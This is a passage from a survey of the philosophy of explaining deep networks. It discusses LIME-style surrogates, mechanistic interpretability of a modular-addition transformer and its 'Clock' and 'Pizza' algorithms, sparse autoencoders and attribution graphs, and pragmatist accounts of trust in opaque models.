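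In the row for (4, 3), the surrogate's output is exactly right, but it ranks the variables wrongly. It gives x the larger effect, 3 against 2, when y has the larger effect at that point, 4 against 3. A user who checked only the outputs would miss this and might give an applicant the wrong advice about what to change.

Flagging can mislead in a similar way. Near (0, 0) the linear surrogate is 0, so both variables seem irrelevant. They nearly are for tiny changes, but the function depends entirely on these two variables.

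The user also needs to know which points the analyst sampled. If the analyst had tried only increases, of up to 2 in each variable, the best linear fit would have given effects of 4 and 3 instead of 3 and 2.

Páez makes the same demand in general terms, quoting Mittelstadt and colleagues, who say that an approximation may mislead users unless they know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. Nobody can write down the missing term for a real network, but an analyst can test the surrogate against the network at fresh points nearby, comparing both their outputs and how those outputs respond to changes in the input, and report how often they disagree. This gives a decent estimate of the typical error, though it can't rule out a sudden jump between the points tested.

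### Which methods qualify

By these standards, a local surrogate such as LIME can be a legitimate idealisation if the analyst reports its range and its errors. LIME also gives a warning when it can't find a reasonably faithful formula. But Fleisher cites work by Krishna and colleagues in which LIME and SHAP, another feature attribution method, often ranked different input variables as most important to the same output, and he mentions that adversaries can manipulate some of these methods. He concludes only that nothing in principle prevents surrogates from giving understanding, and acknowledges that successful uses may have been rare when he wrote.

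Páez, who is often grouped with him, is more doubtful about LIME. He says that people who vary the inputs and watch the outputs reach only weakly supported generalisations, and that real "what if" reasoning requires some knowledge of how the model works. He prefers surrogates that represent the model itself, such as a decision tree that imitates a network over a stated range of inputs. This objection seems too strong, because a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs is also based only on those outputs, and it may resemble the network's inner workings no more than LIME's formula does.

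Some heatmaps are clearly not idealisations of the network they are meant to explain. The guided backpropagation maps in Adebayo and colleagues' tests, for example, looked nearly the same whatever the network had learned. An idealisation has to depend on the thing it represents, as an idealised model of a gas depends on how gases behave.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* argues for using post-hoc methods in science on the basis of "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that the user openly acknowledges. It also reports a finding by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that many popular methods do no better than assigning importance at random. The paper excludes those methods from its defence, so its argument supports only methods that have already passed a separate test.

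Written rationales are another doubtful case. Páez describes a proposal by Ehsan and colleagues to have AI systems produce plausible reasons like those people invent when pressed to explain what they did. Unless someone checks a rationale against the model, nothing prevents its central claim from being false.

A surrogate's errors about the network may matter less to someone who wants to understand the world rather than the network. Sullivan, in work that Beisbart and Räz discuss, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a disease through an opaque model is "link uncertainty", or not knowing how the model relates to the disease. One of her cases is a network that identifies melanoma. If researchers infer from a surrogate that the network relies on a certain kind of skin mark, they can study patients to find out whether the mark is a sign of melanoma. It could be a sign even if the surrogate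 is a poor description of the network.

### Replies from philosophers who require truth

Beisbart and Räz summarise three factivist positions, and the product xy can illustrate how they differ. Insa Lawler holds that falsehoods can help people reach understanding without being part of what they understand. On her view, the formula 3x + 2y − 6 is a tool that helps the user understand a truth, namely that near (2, 3) the output rises by about 3 for each unit of x and about 2 for each unit of y.

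Jonathan Kvanvig argues that people who use a false model properly know where it goes wrong and don't believe it is literally true. A careful user of the surrogate correctly believes that 3x + 2y − 6 stays within 0.1 of f(x, y) for small enough changes to x and y, not that the two are equal.

Khalifa sets a higher standard, on which understanding why something happens means knowing an explanation of it, or coming close to knowing one. The correct explanation here is that the model multiplies its inputs. Someone who knows only the surrogate has not learned this, even if she predicts outputs near (2, 3) well, so on Khalifa's view her understanding is slight at best.

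Beisbart and Räz propose a compromise to resolve the dilemma that explanations of deep networks are either too complicated or false. They hold that explanations must be true but understanding need not be. People who want an explanation will have to wait for a true account of how the networks work, but simplified models can give them moderate understanding in the meantime. Beisbart and Räz acknowledge that the compromise is not open to anyone who agrees with Khalifa, because he ties understanding so closely to explanation that there can't be one without the other.

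The proposal that partly false explanations can give understanding is sensible, but it doesn't specify which ones do. The model 3x + 2y − 6 would satisfy it equally well at (2.1, 3.1) and at (4, 5). We still need error estimates and stated ranges to tell these cases apart.

### Toy models of training

Theorists who study why training succeeds also rely on models that are false of real networks. Räz calls some of their results *how-possibly* explanations, which show how something could happen, rather than *how-actually* explanations, which show how it did. For example, mathematicians have proved that training certain networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps will not get stuck at a poor solution. Practical networks, which are deep and nonlinear, usually avoid poor solutions too, but perhaps for another reason. The theorems about which functions a network can approximate are also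 how-possibly explanations. Their proofs do not follow the way anyone trains a network, and some early proofs required the number of parameters to grow exponentially with the size of the input.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, collect many such models. The simplest kind has just two weights in a row, so that an input x produces the output w₁w₂x. Suppose that the right answer is sx. Gradient descent in very small steps changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error:

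dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂) and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

If the weights start out equal, their product a = w₁w₂ follows da/dt = 2a(s − a). It grows slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off at s. Starting from a = 0.01, the product reaches half its final value after 0.75 units of time for a pattern of strength 4, and after 2.3 units for a pattern of strength 1. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues proved more generally that, with suitable data and starting weights, a deep linear network learns the patterns in its data one after another, strongest first. Nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones, and the toy model shows one way this could happen.

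Another common simplification treats a network's output as a linear function of its weights near their starting values, just as 3x + 2y − 6 approximates xy near x = 2 and y = 3. Theorists know when it is accurate, namely when the weights barely move during training. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiply the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grow and line up with those of the three neurons. When they multiply it by 30, the weights hardly move, although the error still falls. The linear theory fits the second case but not the first, so a falling error does not show that a network learned as the theory describes.

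Simon and colleagues nevertheless claim that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and propose to call it "learning mechanics". They have five grounds:

- Toy models such as these have exact solutions.
- Networks become simpler to describe in the limit of infinite width or depth, much as the ideal gas law follows from assuming infinitely many particles.
- Simple laws describe some overall measurements of large networks.
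- Theorists can separate the effects of training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.
- Some phenomena recur in very different networks and tasks.

The best of this evidence goes beyond how-possibly explanation. Suppose the loss is ½λw², where λ measures how sharply the loss curves. A training step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηλ)w, which grows without limit if λ is greater than 2/η. Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on a standard set of images, using all the data at every step. They found that the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed there, although the simple example suggests that training would break down at that point. Later theorists explained that the sharpness stays there because the oscillations that begin at this point push the weights towards flatter regions. The theorists' equations closely match the paths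 the weights take in experiments, which is evidence about what actually happens in training.

Other parts of the theory are less developed. The error of large networks falls along a power law as researchers add data, computation or parameters, but no theory can yet reliably predict how steep the curve will be. Simon and colleagues admit that no unified framework covers the nonlinear toy models and that theory plays little role in everyday practice. The evidence supports their claim that a theory is "emerging" better than it supports the confident "will be" in their title. Because they aim to describe averages and other coarse quantities, even a finished theory of this kind would not explain why the applicant scored 0.794.

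### How much of the dispute is verbal

Suppose an analyst gives a bank a surrogate, along with its range and largest known error. A follower of Elgin would say the bank's staff now understand the network through a false model, while a follower of Kvanvig would say they understand it through true beliefs about a useful formula. This part of the dispute is about words, because the staff would make the same predictions and need the same warnings either way. Whether to call the surrogate an "explanation" is also a dispute about words. Páez and Rudin do not call it one and Fleisher does, but the applicant gains nothing from the choice.

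Whether an explanation is true matters in practice when a bank owes someone a reason. Fleisher himself says that if a bank tells an applicant it refused her because of her income, income must be what drove the decision. A surrogate can support that explanation only if somebody has checked that it identifies the right input variable. Developers looking for faults can be less strict. If LIME had been wrong about the snow, testing the network on a few photographs of wolves on grass would have shown it.

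Even writers who accept idealisations should insist on labelling them. Räz asks at a minimum that people mark an idealisation as one, and he warns that later work often drops the label, so that readers mistake an account of how something could happen for an account of how it did. A surrogate model can lose its label in the same way as its explanation passes from the analyst to the loan officer to the applicant. She may read "your income was too low" when nobody remembers the range in which that was true.

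The dispute also affects what researchers should work on. If a good surrogate provides all the understanding anyone needs, they should focus on testing and improving surrogates. But if Beisbart and Räz are right that an explanation has to be true, surrogates are only a stopgap, and it matters a great deal whether anyone can find a true account of a deep network that people can follow.

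## The view that a network's learned mechanism can be recovered

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability expect to find true accounts of deep networks in terms people can understand. Philosophers have defended this expectation by comparing networks to living things, and by asking what a network must contain if it does well on inputs that were not in its training data. The most thorough evidence comes from a very small network that learned to add.

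### Studying a network like an organism

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that people should study a sufficiently complex network as biologists study an organism. Nobody designed its inner workings, so there is no design to look up. Biologists explain an organism's abilities by describing mechanisms, meaning the parts responsible and how they work together. To find a mechanism, they divide an ability into simpler tasks (decomposition) and work out which part performs each task (localisation). Sometimes they can also rebuild the mechanism and see whether it still works (recomposition).

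Kästner and Crook accept that LIME and similar methods help in particular situations, but doubt that any number of separate results would show how a network works. One of their examples is CLIP, which learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap could have highlighted the label but wouldn't have explained why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new cases.

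Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron in the first five layers, and grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect. Some seemed to detect curves, and the team traced the connections from these neurons back towards the pixels. The resulting circuit has about 50,000 parameters but can be described briefly. The first neurons respond to small striped patches, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into clean curves.

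The neurons might instead have been detecting a few particular curved objects. To rule this out, the team showed the network artificial curves, and the neurons responded regardless of colour or fill. One researcher then built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand according to the description, and this detector responded to the same images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a *severe* test, which a false hypothesis would probably have failed.

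The hand-built circuit alone shows only that the described procedure can detect curves, not that the original network uses it, since a different procedure might respond in nearly the same way. The evidence is stronger because the team had also derived the steps from the original network's weights. But the evidence covers one ability in the early layers of one network, and Kästner and Crook want to know how a network works as a whole.

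One objection to the comparison with biology is that neuroscientists still can't explain the brain after decades of trying. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are much easier to study, because researchers know every connection and the training data, can perform any experiment with perfect precision, and can choose to build networks that are easier to investigate. This is a good reply about testing hypotheses, but these advantages help less with thinking of the right hypothesis, which remains difficult even when all the weights are known.

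### Explanations already inside the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a more general reason to expect success. They propose that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract.

The argument begins with compression. A long table of a pendulum's positions has structure because an equation and a starting point can reproduce it, whereas a table of random numbers has no shorter description. Training data also have structure, because they come from a world with regularities, and a network can do well on new data only by learning some of that structure. Such a network must therefore contain internal structures that are more compact than a list of memorised answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal description of these internal structures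 and how they produce the network's behaviour.

On this view, an explanation of a network can be right or wrong. An explanation that matches the network's outputs is *behaviourally faithful*, but to be *explanatorily faithful*, its intermediate steps must also match what happens in the network, layer by layer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements on its explanations:

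- **Model-level.** The explanation concerns the network alone. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. A chatbot adds a procedure for choosing among them, and perhaps a search tool, so an explanation of the chatbot's behaviour that relies on these is at the level of the system.
- **Ontic.** The explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. A LIME formula is not ontic, because the network contains no such formula, even if it helps people predict outputs.
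- **Causal-mechanistic.** The explanation follows the process from input to output, without gaps. It isn't enough to show that some neuron is usually active when the network gives a certain answer, or to say what a part is for.
- **Falsifiable.** The explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trace this requirement to Karl Popper. OpenAI's account of the bracket-counting circuit met it by predicting that the model would fail on very long lists.

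These requirements exclude most of the explanations that Fleisher and Páez defend. They are also hard for mechanistic work to meet, since most published circuits leave some gap between input and output.

The argument has two weak points. First, a network needs some structure to do well on new data, but perhaps not much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that it may have memorised some answers and may handle others with a collection of unreliable rules of thumb, in which case the true explanation could be long and dull. Second, people may not be able to understand a structure even if it is compact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original document but no clearer. So the argument gives reason to expect that a true explanation exists, but leaves open whether anyone could understand it.

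### How a network adds 50 and 80

In at least one case, researchers have explained a network's learned mechanism in a way people can follow. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves 17. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

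Counting modulo 113 is like counting on a clock with 113 hours, and according to Nanda and colleagues the network uses this fact. It first turns each input into a position on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, it represents the number a by

cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113)

These are the coordinates of a point that has gone ka/113 of the way round the circle. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When k = 14, the point for 50 goes round 700/113 times, which leaves it 22/113 of a turn from the start. The point for 80 ends up 103/113 of a turn from the start.

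The network then has to add the two angles. Writing w for 2πk/113, it can do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

In the example, 22/113 and 103/113 of a turn add up to one full turn plus 12/113. This ends 12/113 of a turn from the start, which is the correct position for 17 when k = 14.

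Finally, the network scores every possible answer c. It uses another identity to combine the results of the previous step into cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b and c are at the same point on the circle. The network adds these values over its five frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

It needs several frequencies because one leaves near misses. With k = 14, moving eight places along the number line comes within 1/113 of a turn of where it started, so 25 scores almost as well as 17. The other frequencies separate them. This table gives the scores for 50 + 80, with all frequencies counting equally (the real network weights them somewhat differently):

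| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The five waves all peak together only at 17.

### Checking the account against the network

A mathematician could have invented this procedure without looking at any network, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that their network used it.

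The researchers began with the weights. Any pattern over the 113 numbers can be broken into waves of 56 different frequencies. The network's representation of its inputs contained noticeable amounts of only six, and the network barely used one of those later. The weights that turn neuron activity into scores consisted almost entirely of the other five frequencies. When the researchers combined the neurons' activity as those weights do, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation in each result. A weighted sum of the five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

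For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

The most convincing tests involved changing the network. If the account is right, replacing parts of the network with the formulas should do little harm to its performance, and removing what the formulas describe should ruin it. Before these changes, the network's loss was about 0.00000024.

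| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the activity of 433 neurons with the fitted formulas | Rises by 3%, with no effect on accuracy |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activity that represent the sum a + b at the five frequencies | Falls by 77% |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | Falls by 70% |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the scores | Rises significantly |
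| Remove the ten patterns of neuron activity (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) that the scores depend on | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

Some of these changes made the network better at addition, so the account describes a cleaner procedure, which the real network carries out with some noise that slightly worsens its performance. Even the standard example of a recovered mechanism is therefore an idealisation. It differs from a LIME formula in that its intermediate steps correspond to identifiable parts of the network and anyone can measure its errors on all 12,769 questions.

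The account also explained a puzzle about training. The network soon got every training question right, but it failed on most others until about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues looked for the five frequencies in earlier versions of the network and found that it memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the trigonometric procedure until about 9,400. The sudden improvement on new questions came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Training constantly favoured smaller weights, and the procedure needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this case to illustrate that mechanistic work can explain how networks learn as well as what they compute.

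This is about as good as explanations of learned models get. It is nearly exact, it covers every input, and a reader who remembers some trigonometry can follow it. It also let people find out when the procedure had formed, which they couldn't have learned from the network's answers. If all networks were like this one, we wouldn't have to choose between explanations that are too complicated and explanations that are false.

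### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon found that slightly different networks might do the same sum in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They use the name *Clock* for the procedure that Nanda's team described, which multiplies sines and cosines of the two inputs. A transformer can multiply using attention, which normally depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues held attention constant in some of their networks, and these seemed to use a different procedure, the *Pizza*.

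The Pizza also places both numbers on a circle, then takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both give 4. The halfway point is in the direction of 2 in both cases, though it is closer to the centre for 12 and 4. In general, all pairs with the same sum have halfway points on a single line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the halfway point is nearest to, which is like picking a slice of a pizza.

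This procedure has a blind spot. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their halfway point at the centre even though their sums differ. A network using the Pizza should be less sure of its answer the closer two numbers are to being opposite. The formulas for the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

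The extra factor in the second formula shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite points.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with constant attention but not in the ordinary one. They also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared its scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation. The Clock formula accounted for about 75%, even though it misdescribes how the network works. A high percentage is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism unless somebody has tested the alternatives.

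In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two mechanisms. They took one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong's team had trained, and looked at the activity of all the neurons that share a frequency as a group, just before their nonlinear step. In both networks, this activity formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza account predicts. The Clock account predicts a circle. The researchers conclude, from a theorem and from tests on many trained networks, that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

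If Moisescu-Pareja's team is right, Nanda and colleagues may have been wrong about the middle of the process. The team studied networks that add modulo 59, so its result doesn't directly refute an account of a different network, but that account relied on the same use of attention. The accounts of the beginning and the end are more secure, because both teams agree that these networks place their inputs on circles at particular frequencies, and both formulas contain the wave that peaks at the right answer.

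An overlapping team had already described what the procedures share. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which several remainders together identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, as frequency 14 narrowed it to 17 and a few near misses, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. This more general explanation holds whether a network uses a Clock or a Pizza, but it gives less detail about any particular network. Whether such accounts compete is part of the wider question of whether a network has one correct explanation.

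Reassuringly, the explanation was precise enough for other researchers to find the doubtful step, which they could not have done with a vaguer one. But finding it took more than two years, even though the task is one of the most closely studied in the field.

### Finding the parts of a larger network

A language model has no obvious equivalent of the circle. Researchers have to identify its parts before they can say how the parts interact. Single neurons make poor parts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept is often spread over many neurons. Researchers instead look for *internal features*, which are patterns in a network's activity that seem to represent something, such as a place or a word class.

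A small example shows how patterns can share neurons. Suppose that two neurons carry three internal features, A, B and C, and that each one adds its own pattern to the neurons' activity:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the activity is (−1, 1.74), then B may be present with a strength of 2. Someone who looked only at the first neuron would see −1 and couldn't tell whether B or C was present.

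A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller kind of network that tries to recover such patterns. Researchers record a model's activity at one layer over a large amount of text. For each recording x, the autoencoder calculates strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative, for a long list of candidate patterns d₁, d₂ and so on. It then tries to rebuild the recording as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Training adjusts the patterns and the way it calculates the strengths to reduce

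(the squared difference between x and the rebuilt version) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term penalises using many patterns at once, and the number λ sets the size of the penalty. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest strengths and set the rest to zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a pattern is strongest and label the pattern.

The penalty matters because different combinations of patterns can produce the same activity. The activity (−1, 1.74) could come from B with a strength of 2, or from A, B and C with strengths of 1, 3 and 1. The autoencoder gives the first answer because it uses fewer patterns. If the model had all three active, that answer would be wrong, and no one could tell from the recording.

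Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this point in general terms. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that a model's internal features add up linearly and that few are active at once. The choice of design adds further assumptions, such as that a weakly active feature is rarely important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think some such assumptions are unavoidable and that researchers do best to admit them. In the terms of the previous view, a sparse autoencoder may introduce an idealisation even though its users want an ontic explanation.

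Labels also need testing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three conditions for saying that a pattern represents something. If a pattern is labelled "French text", its activity should indicate whether a text is French. Removing the pattern should make the model worse at dealing with French. Inserting it while the model reads English should make the model more likely to treat the text as French. The third condition matters because a pattern that could never misrepresent a text as French could hardly represent French. Reading the texts on which a pattern is strongest checks only the first condition.

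An *attribution graph* shows how a model's internal features affect one another on a single prompt. The analyst records which features are active at each layer, holds the model's attention fixed at the values it had for that prompt, and replaces the layers' nonlinear steps with suitable substitutes. The effect of one feature on a later one is then its strength multiplied by the weight between them. For example, a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contribute 3. If another feature contributes −1 and the part of the activity that the substitutes failed to capture contributes 0.5, the later feature's total input is 2.5. The analyst draws an arrow for each contribution, works back from the model's answer to the words of the prompt, and removes the arrows for contributions too small to matter.

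The result is a causal hypothesis about one answer to one prompt. It doesn't explain how the model would handle a different prompt, where the attention would be different. It also describes a replacement for the model, so Rudin's worry about simpler stand-ins applies here too. A large arrow from the uncaptured part shows a gap in the explanation at that point, but a small one doesn't prove that the rest is right. Testing the hypothesis requires suppressing or strengthening an internal feature in the original model and seeing whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

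### What the small network made easy

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their success depended on working with a small network and a simple task. A single circuit performed the whole task, whereas larger models use more circuits, and larger ones, for much harder tasks. The analysis took much manual effort, and they think researchers will have to automate it for larger models.

The addition network had other advantages. Researchers could test their explanation on every possible input. Nobody can list everything that people might type into a language model, so researchers can only test an explanation on a sample, and it may fail on other inputs. The addition task also had an exact definition, so researchers knew what the network was supposed to compute, whereas there is no comparable definition of answering a question well. Finally, mathematicians had understood waves and circles for centuries,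 so the right concepts were already available.

Kästner and Crook respond to several doubts about larger networks. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, but they point out that nobody needs to examine each one, because the same patterns often recur. InceptionV1, for instance, has many neurons that detect the same shape at different angles, so one explanation covers all of them. If functions don't line up with single neurons or layers, researchers can look for parts spread across several of them. Even if new models appear faster than anyone can study them, findings about one model may carry over to the next, since developers increasingly use similar designs.

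These replies show that the project isn't hopeless, and Kästner and Crook claim no more than that for most of them. As they say, how far a network divides into separate parts is an empirical question and a matter of degree. They also allow that a fairly abstract description of a model may be enough for some purposes. This is sensible, but it lowers the standard, because an abstract account of a few important abilities falls far short of both the complete causal chain in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition and an account of how the whole network works.

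A full account of a model would still leave out part of what people want to know about an AI system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a system which runs a model many times, gives it tools or combines it with other models may behave in ways that are hard to predict from the model alone. They compare such a system to a market, which is hard to understand by studying individual traders. Kästner and Crook also accept that mechanistic work can't predict everything a model will do in society.

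The most fundamental uncertainty is whether large models use concepts that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if a model relies on it and people can't translate it into human terms, however hard they try. They think interpretability depends on the assumption that most of a model's important behaviour doesn't involve alien concepts. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and say they offer no argument that it is true. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists have often invented new concepts when the old ones failed.

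Multiplication modulo a prime number gives some support to the optimists. Networks can learn it as well as they learn addition, but their inner workings looked much less orderly, with a mixture of all frequencies where the addition network had five. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the disorder to researchers having looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order, which suits addition. The numbers can also be ordered as powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few clear frequencies appear, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

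The network was orderly, but it had looked uninterpretable because people were examining it in the wrong terms. Mathematicians already knew the right terms in this case, and someone only had to think of trying them. A researcher who finds no order in a language model can't tell whether the model has none, whether it uses concepts that no human could learn, or whether it would become clear if examined in better terms.

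## The view that explanations should be judged by their use

Pragmatists think that an explanation is good if it helps with practical problems. For example, a bank that scores loan applicants with a deep network needs to know whether the scores are accurate and whether they discriminate illegally. It cannot wait until researchers find out whether deep networks use concepts that people can learn. If something other than an explanation helps the bank more, pragmatists think the bank should use that instead.

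### Doing without interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan defended a strong version of this view in *Against Interpretability* (2020). As Beisbart and Räz describe her argument, people want interpretability to serve other goals, such as justifying the use of a model, dealing with discrimination, or combining a model's output with human judgement. People can describe these goals without mentioning interpretability, so Krishnan thinks they should pursue them without it.

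Testing for discrimination shows how this might work. Suppose a bank suspects that its network marks down foreign-born applicants. It could compare how often the network refuses foreign-born and native-born applicants who would have repaid their loans. The bank doesn't need to know anything about the network's layers to do this. It does need repayment records, which it lacks for everyone it refused, but an explanation of the network wouldn't supply those either.

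In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similar approach to medicine. He argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it may prevent hospitals from making sure that a model works on new patients, or from getting the best decisions out of doctors and models together.

Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability may also be valuable for its own sake, because understanding is an aim of science. But they acknowledge that scientists try to understand what they find worth studying, and few people would study a bank's scoring network out of curiosity. Their better reply is that understanding may be an "all-purpose means", useful for many goals, like money. People want money for what it buys, but it would be odd to tell them to pursue food and housing without it.

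Explanations are like money in that they are most useful to people who don't yet know what they will need. Direct tests catch only the faults that somebody has thought to test for. A developer who had never thought about backgrounds would have had no reason to try the husky network on wolves standing on grass, but LIME's explanations provided one. Unlike money, which every shop accepts, an explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to the applicant.

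Krishnan's argument also fails when somebody is entitled to reasons. Beisbart and Räz suggest that the legal right to an explanation is really a right to a justification, since the refused applicant wants to know what justified the refusal. The bank can't tell her that without explaining the decision to some extent, though it needn't explain how the whole network works. Getting the reasons is the goal here, so nobody can state the goal first and then ask whether an explanation is the best way to reach it.

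### What explanation algorithms can answer

In 2024 a group of philosophers and computer scientists asked what people can reasonably expect of explanation algorithms such as LIME. They criticised the common reasoning that a network lacks explainability, that an algorithm provides it, and that people will then trust the network. A bank employee, for example, may be able to explain a decision without convincing the person it affects. People also trust models for other reasons, such as a good record or the reputation of the company that sells them.

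To find out what the algorithms do provide, the group imagined Alice, a curious person whose spam filter has just marked an email as spam. These are most of the questions they thought she might ask:

| Alice's question | What an answer requires |
|---|---|
| Why did the filter mark this email as spam? | The data and the decisions that went into making the filter |
| How does the filter tell spam from other email? | A simple function of things Alice can name, such as the sender's domain |
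| How does the filter work? | A description of the whole training procedure |
| Does it work like my old filter? | For a "no", one email on which they disagree; for a "yes", far more than a sample of emails on which they agree |
| Why does it disagree with me? | Knowledge of what Alice herself relies on, which she may not have |
| What is spam? | A definition that people accept |

The group concluded that current algorithms help explain only how the filter tells spam from other email. To do this, an algorithm has to approximate the filter with a simpler function and translate what the filter uses into terms that people understand. For example, the filter might rely on a number calculated from the entire email that is high when the email contains the word "money". A formula containing this number is useless to Alice until somebody discovers the connection, and some numbers may not correspond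 to any word. The group thought that algorithms for approximation were fairly advanced, but that doing both at once was still an open problem.

They were too strict in excluding Alice's question about a single email because a full answer would cover how the filter was made. In Räz's classification, the email and the trained filter can together explain the output, which is what LIME attempts. They were right to make only modest claims about trust and fairness, since no formula about the words in an email can establish either.

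### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that people can be justified in believing a computer's results without being able to follow how it reached them. They are writing about simulations and start from Humphreys's definition of opacity, which they read as saying that a process is opaque to someone who can't access and check every step that would justify the result. If justification required checking every step, scientists would not be justified in believing the results of most simulations.

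They therefore propose *computational reliabilism*, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not anyone has inspected the steps. The evidence of reliability has to come from outside the process, and they name four sources of it. Applied to the loan network, these would be roughly as follows:

- **Verification and validation.** Programmers check that the software calculates what it is meant to, and compare predicted defaults with actual ones.
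- **Robustness analysis.** Analysts change the settings or the starting weights, and see whether the scores stay much the same.
- **A history of successes and failures.** The bank looks at how similar models have done before.
- **Expert knowledge.** People who know about lending judge whether the method and its results make sense.

We can calculate how much trust a good record justifies. Suppose the bank checks the network on 1,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no serious errors. If the rate of serious errors were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. But a rate just below 0.3% would still mean almost 3,000 serious errors among a million applicants, and the bound applies only if future applicants resemble those in the sample.

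It is hard to know whether new cases resemble past ones. With the chest X-rays marked "portable", nobody would have known that a change of machines mattered without knowing what the network was responding to. Scientists who run simulations can judge this better because they wrote the equations and know their assumptions. Durán and Formanek think that much of their account applies to other uses of computers if suitable methods are available, but expert knowledge is a weaker source of evidence about a network whose rules nobody wrote.

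A good track record is still enough for many everyday uses. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, points out that explanations take time to develop and use computing power, which customers often pay for. He cites studies of media recommendations and search suggestions in which the effort of reading an explanation could outweigh its benefits.

### What Google DeepMind's team gave up

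In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had spent years looking for mechanisms, adopted much of the pragmatist view. The team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had led the work on the network that learned to add.

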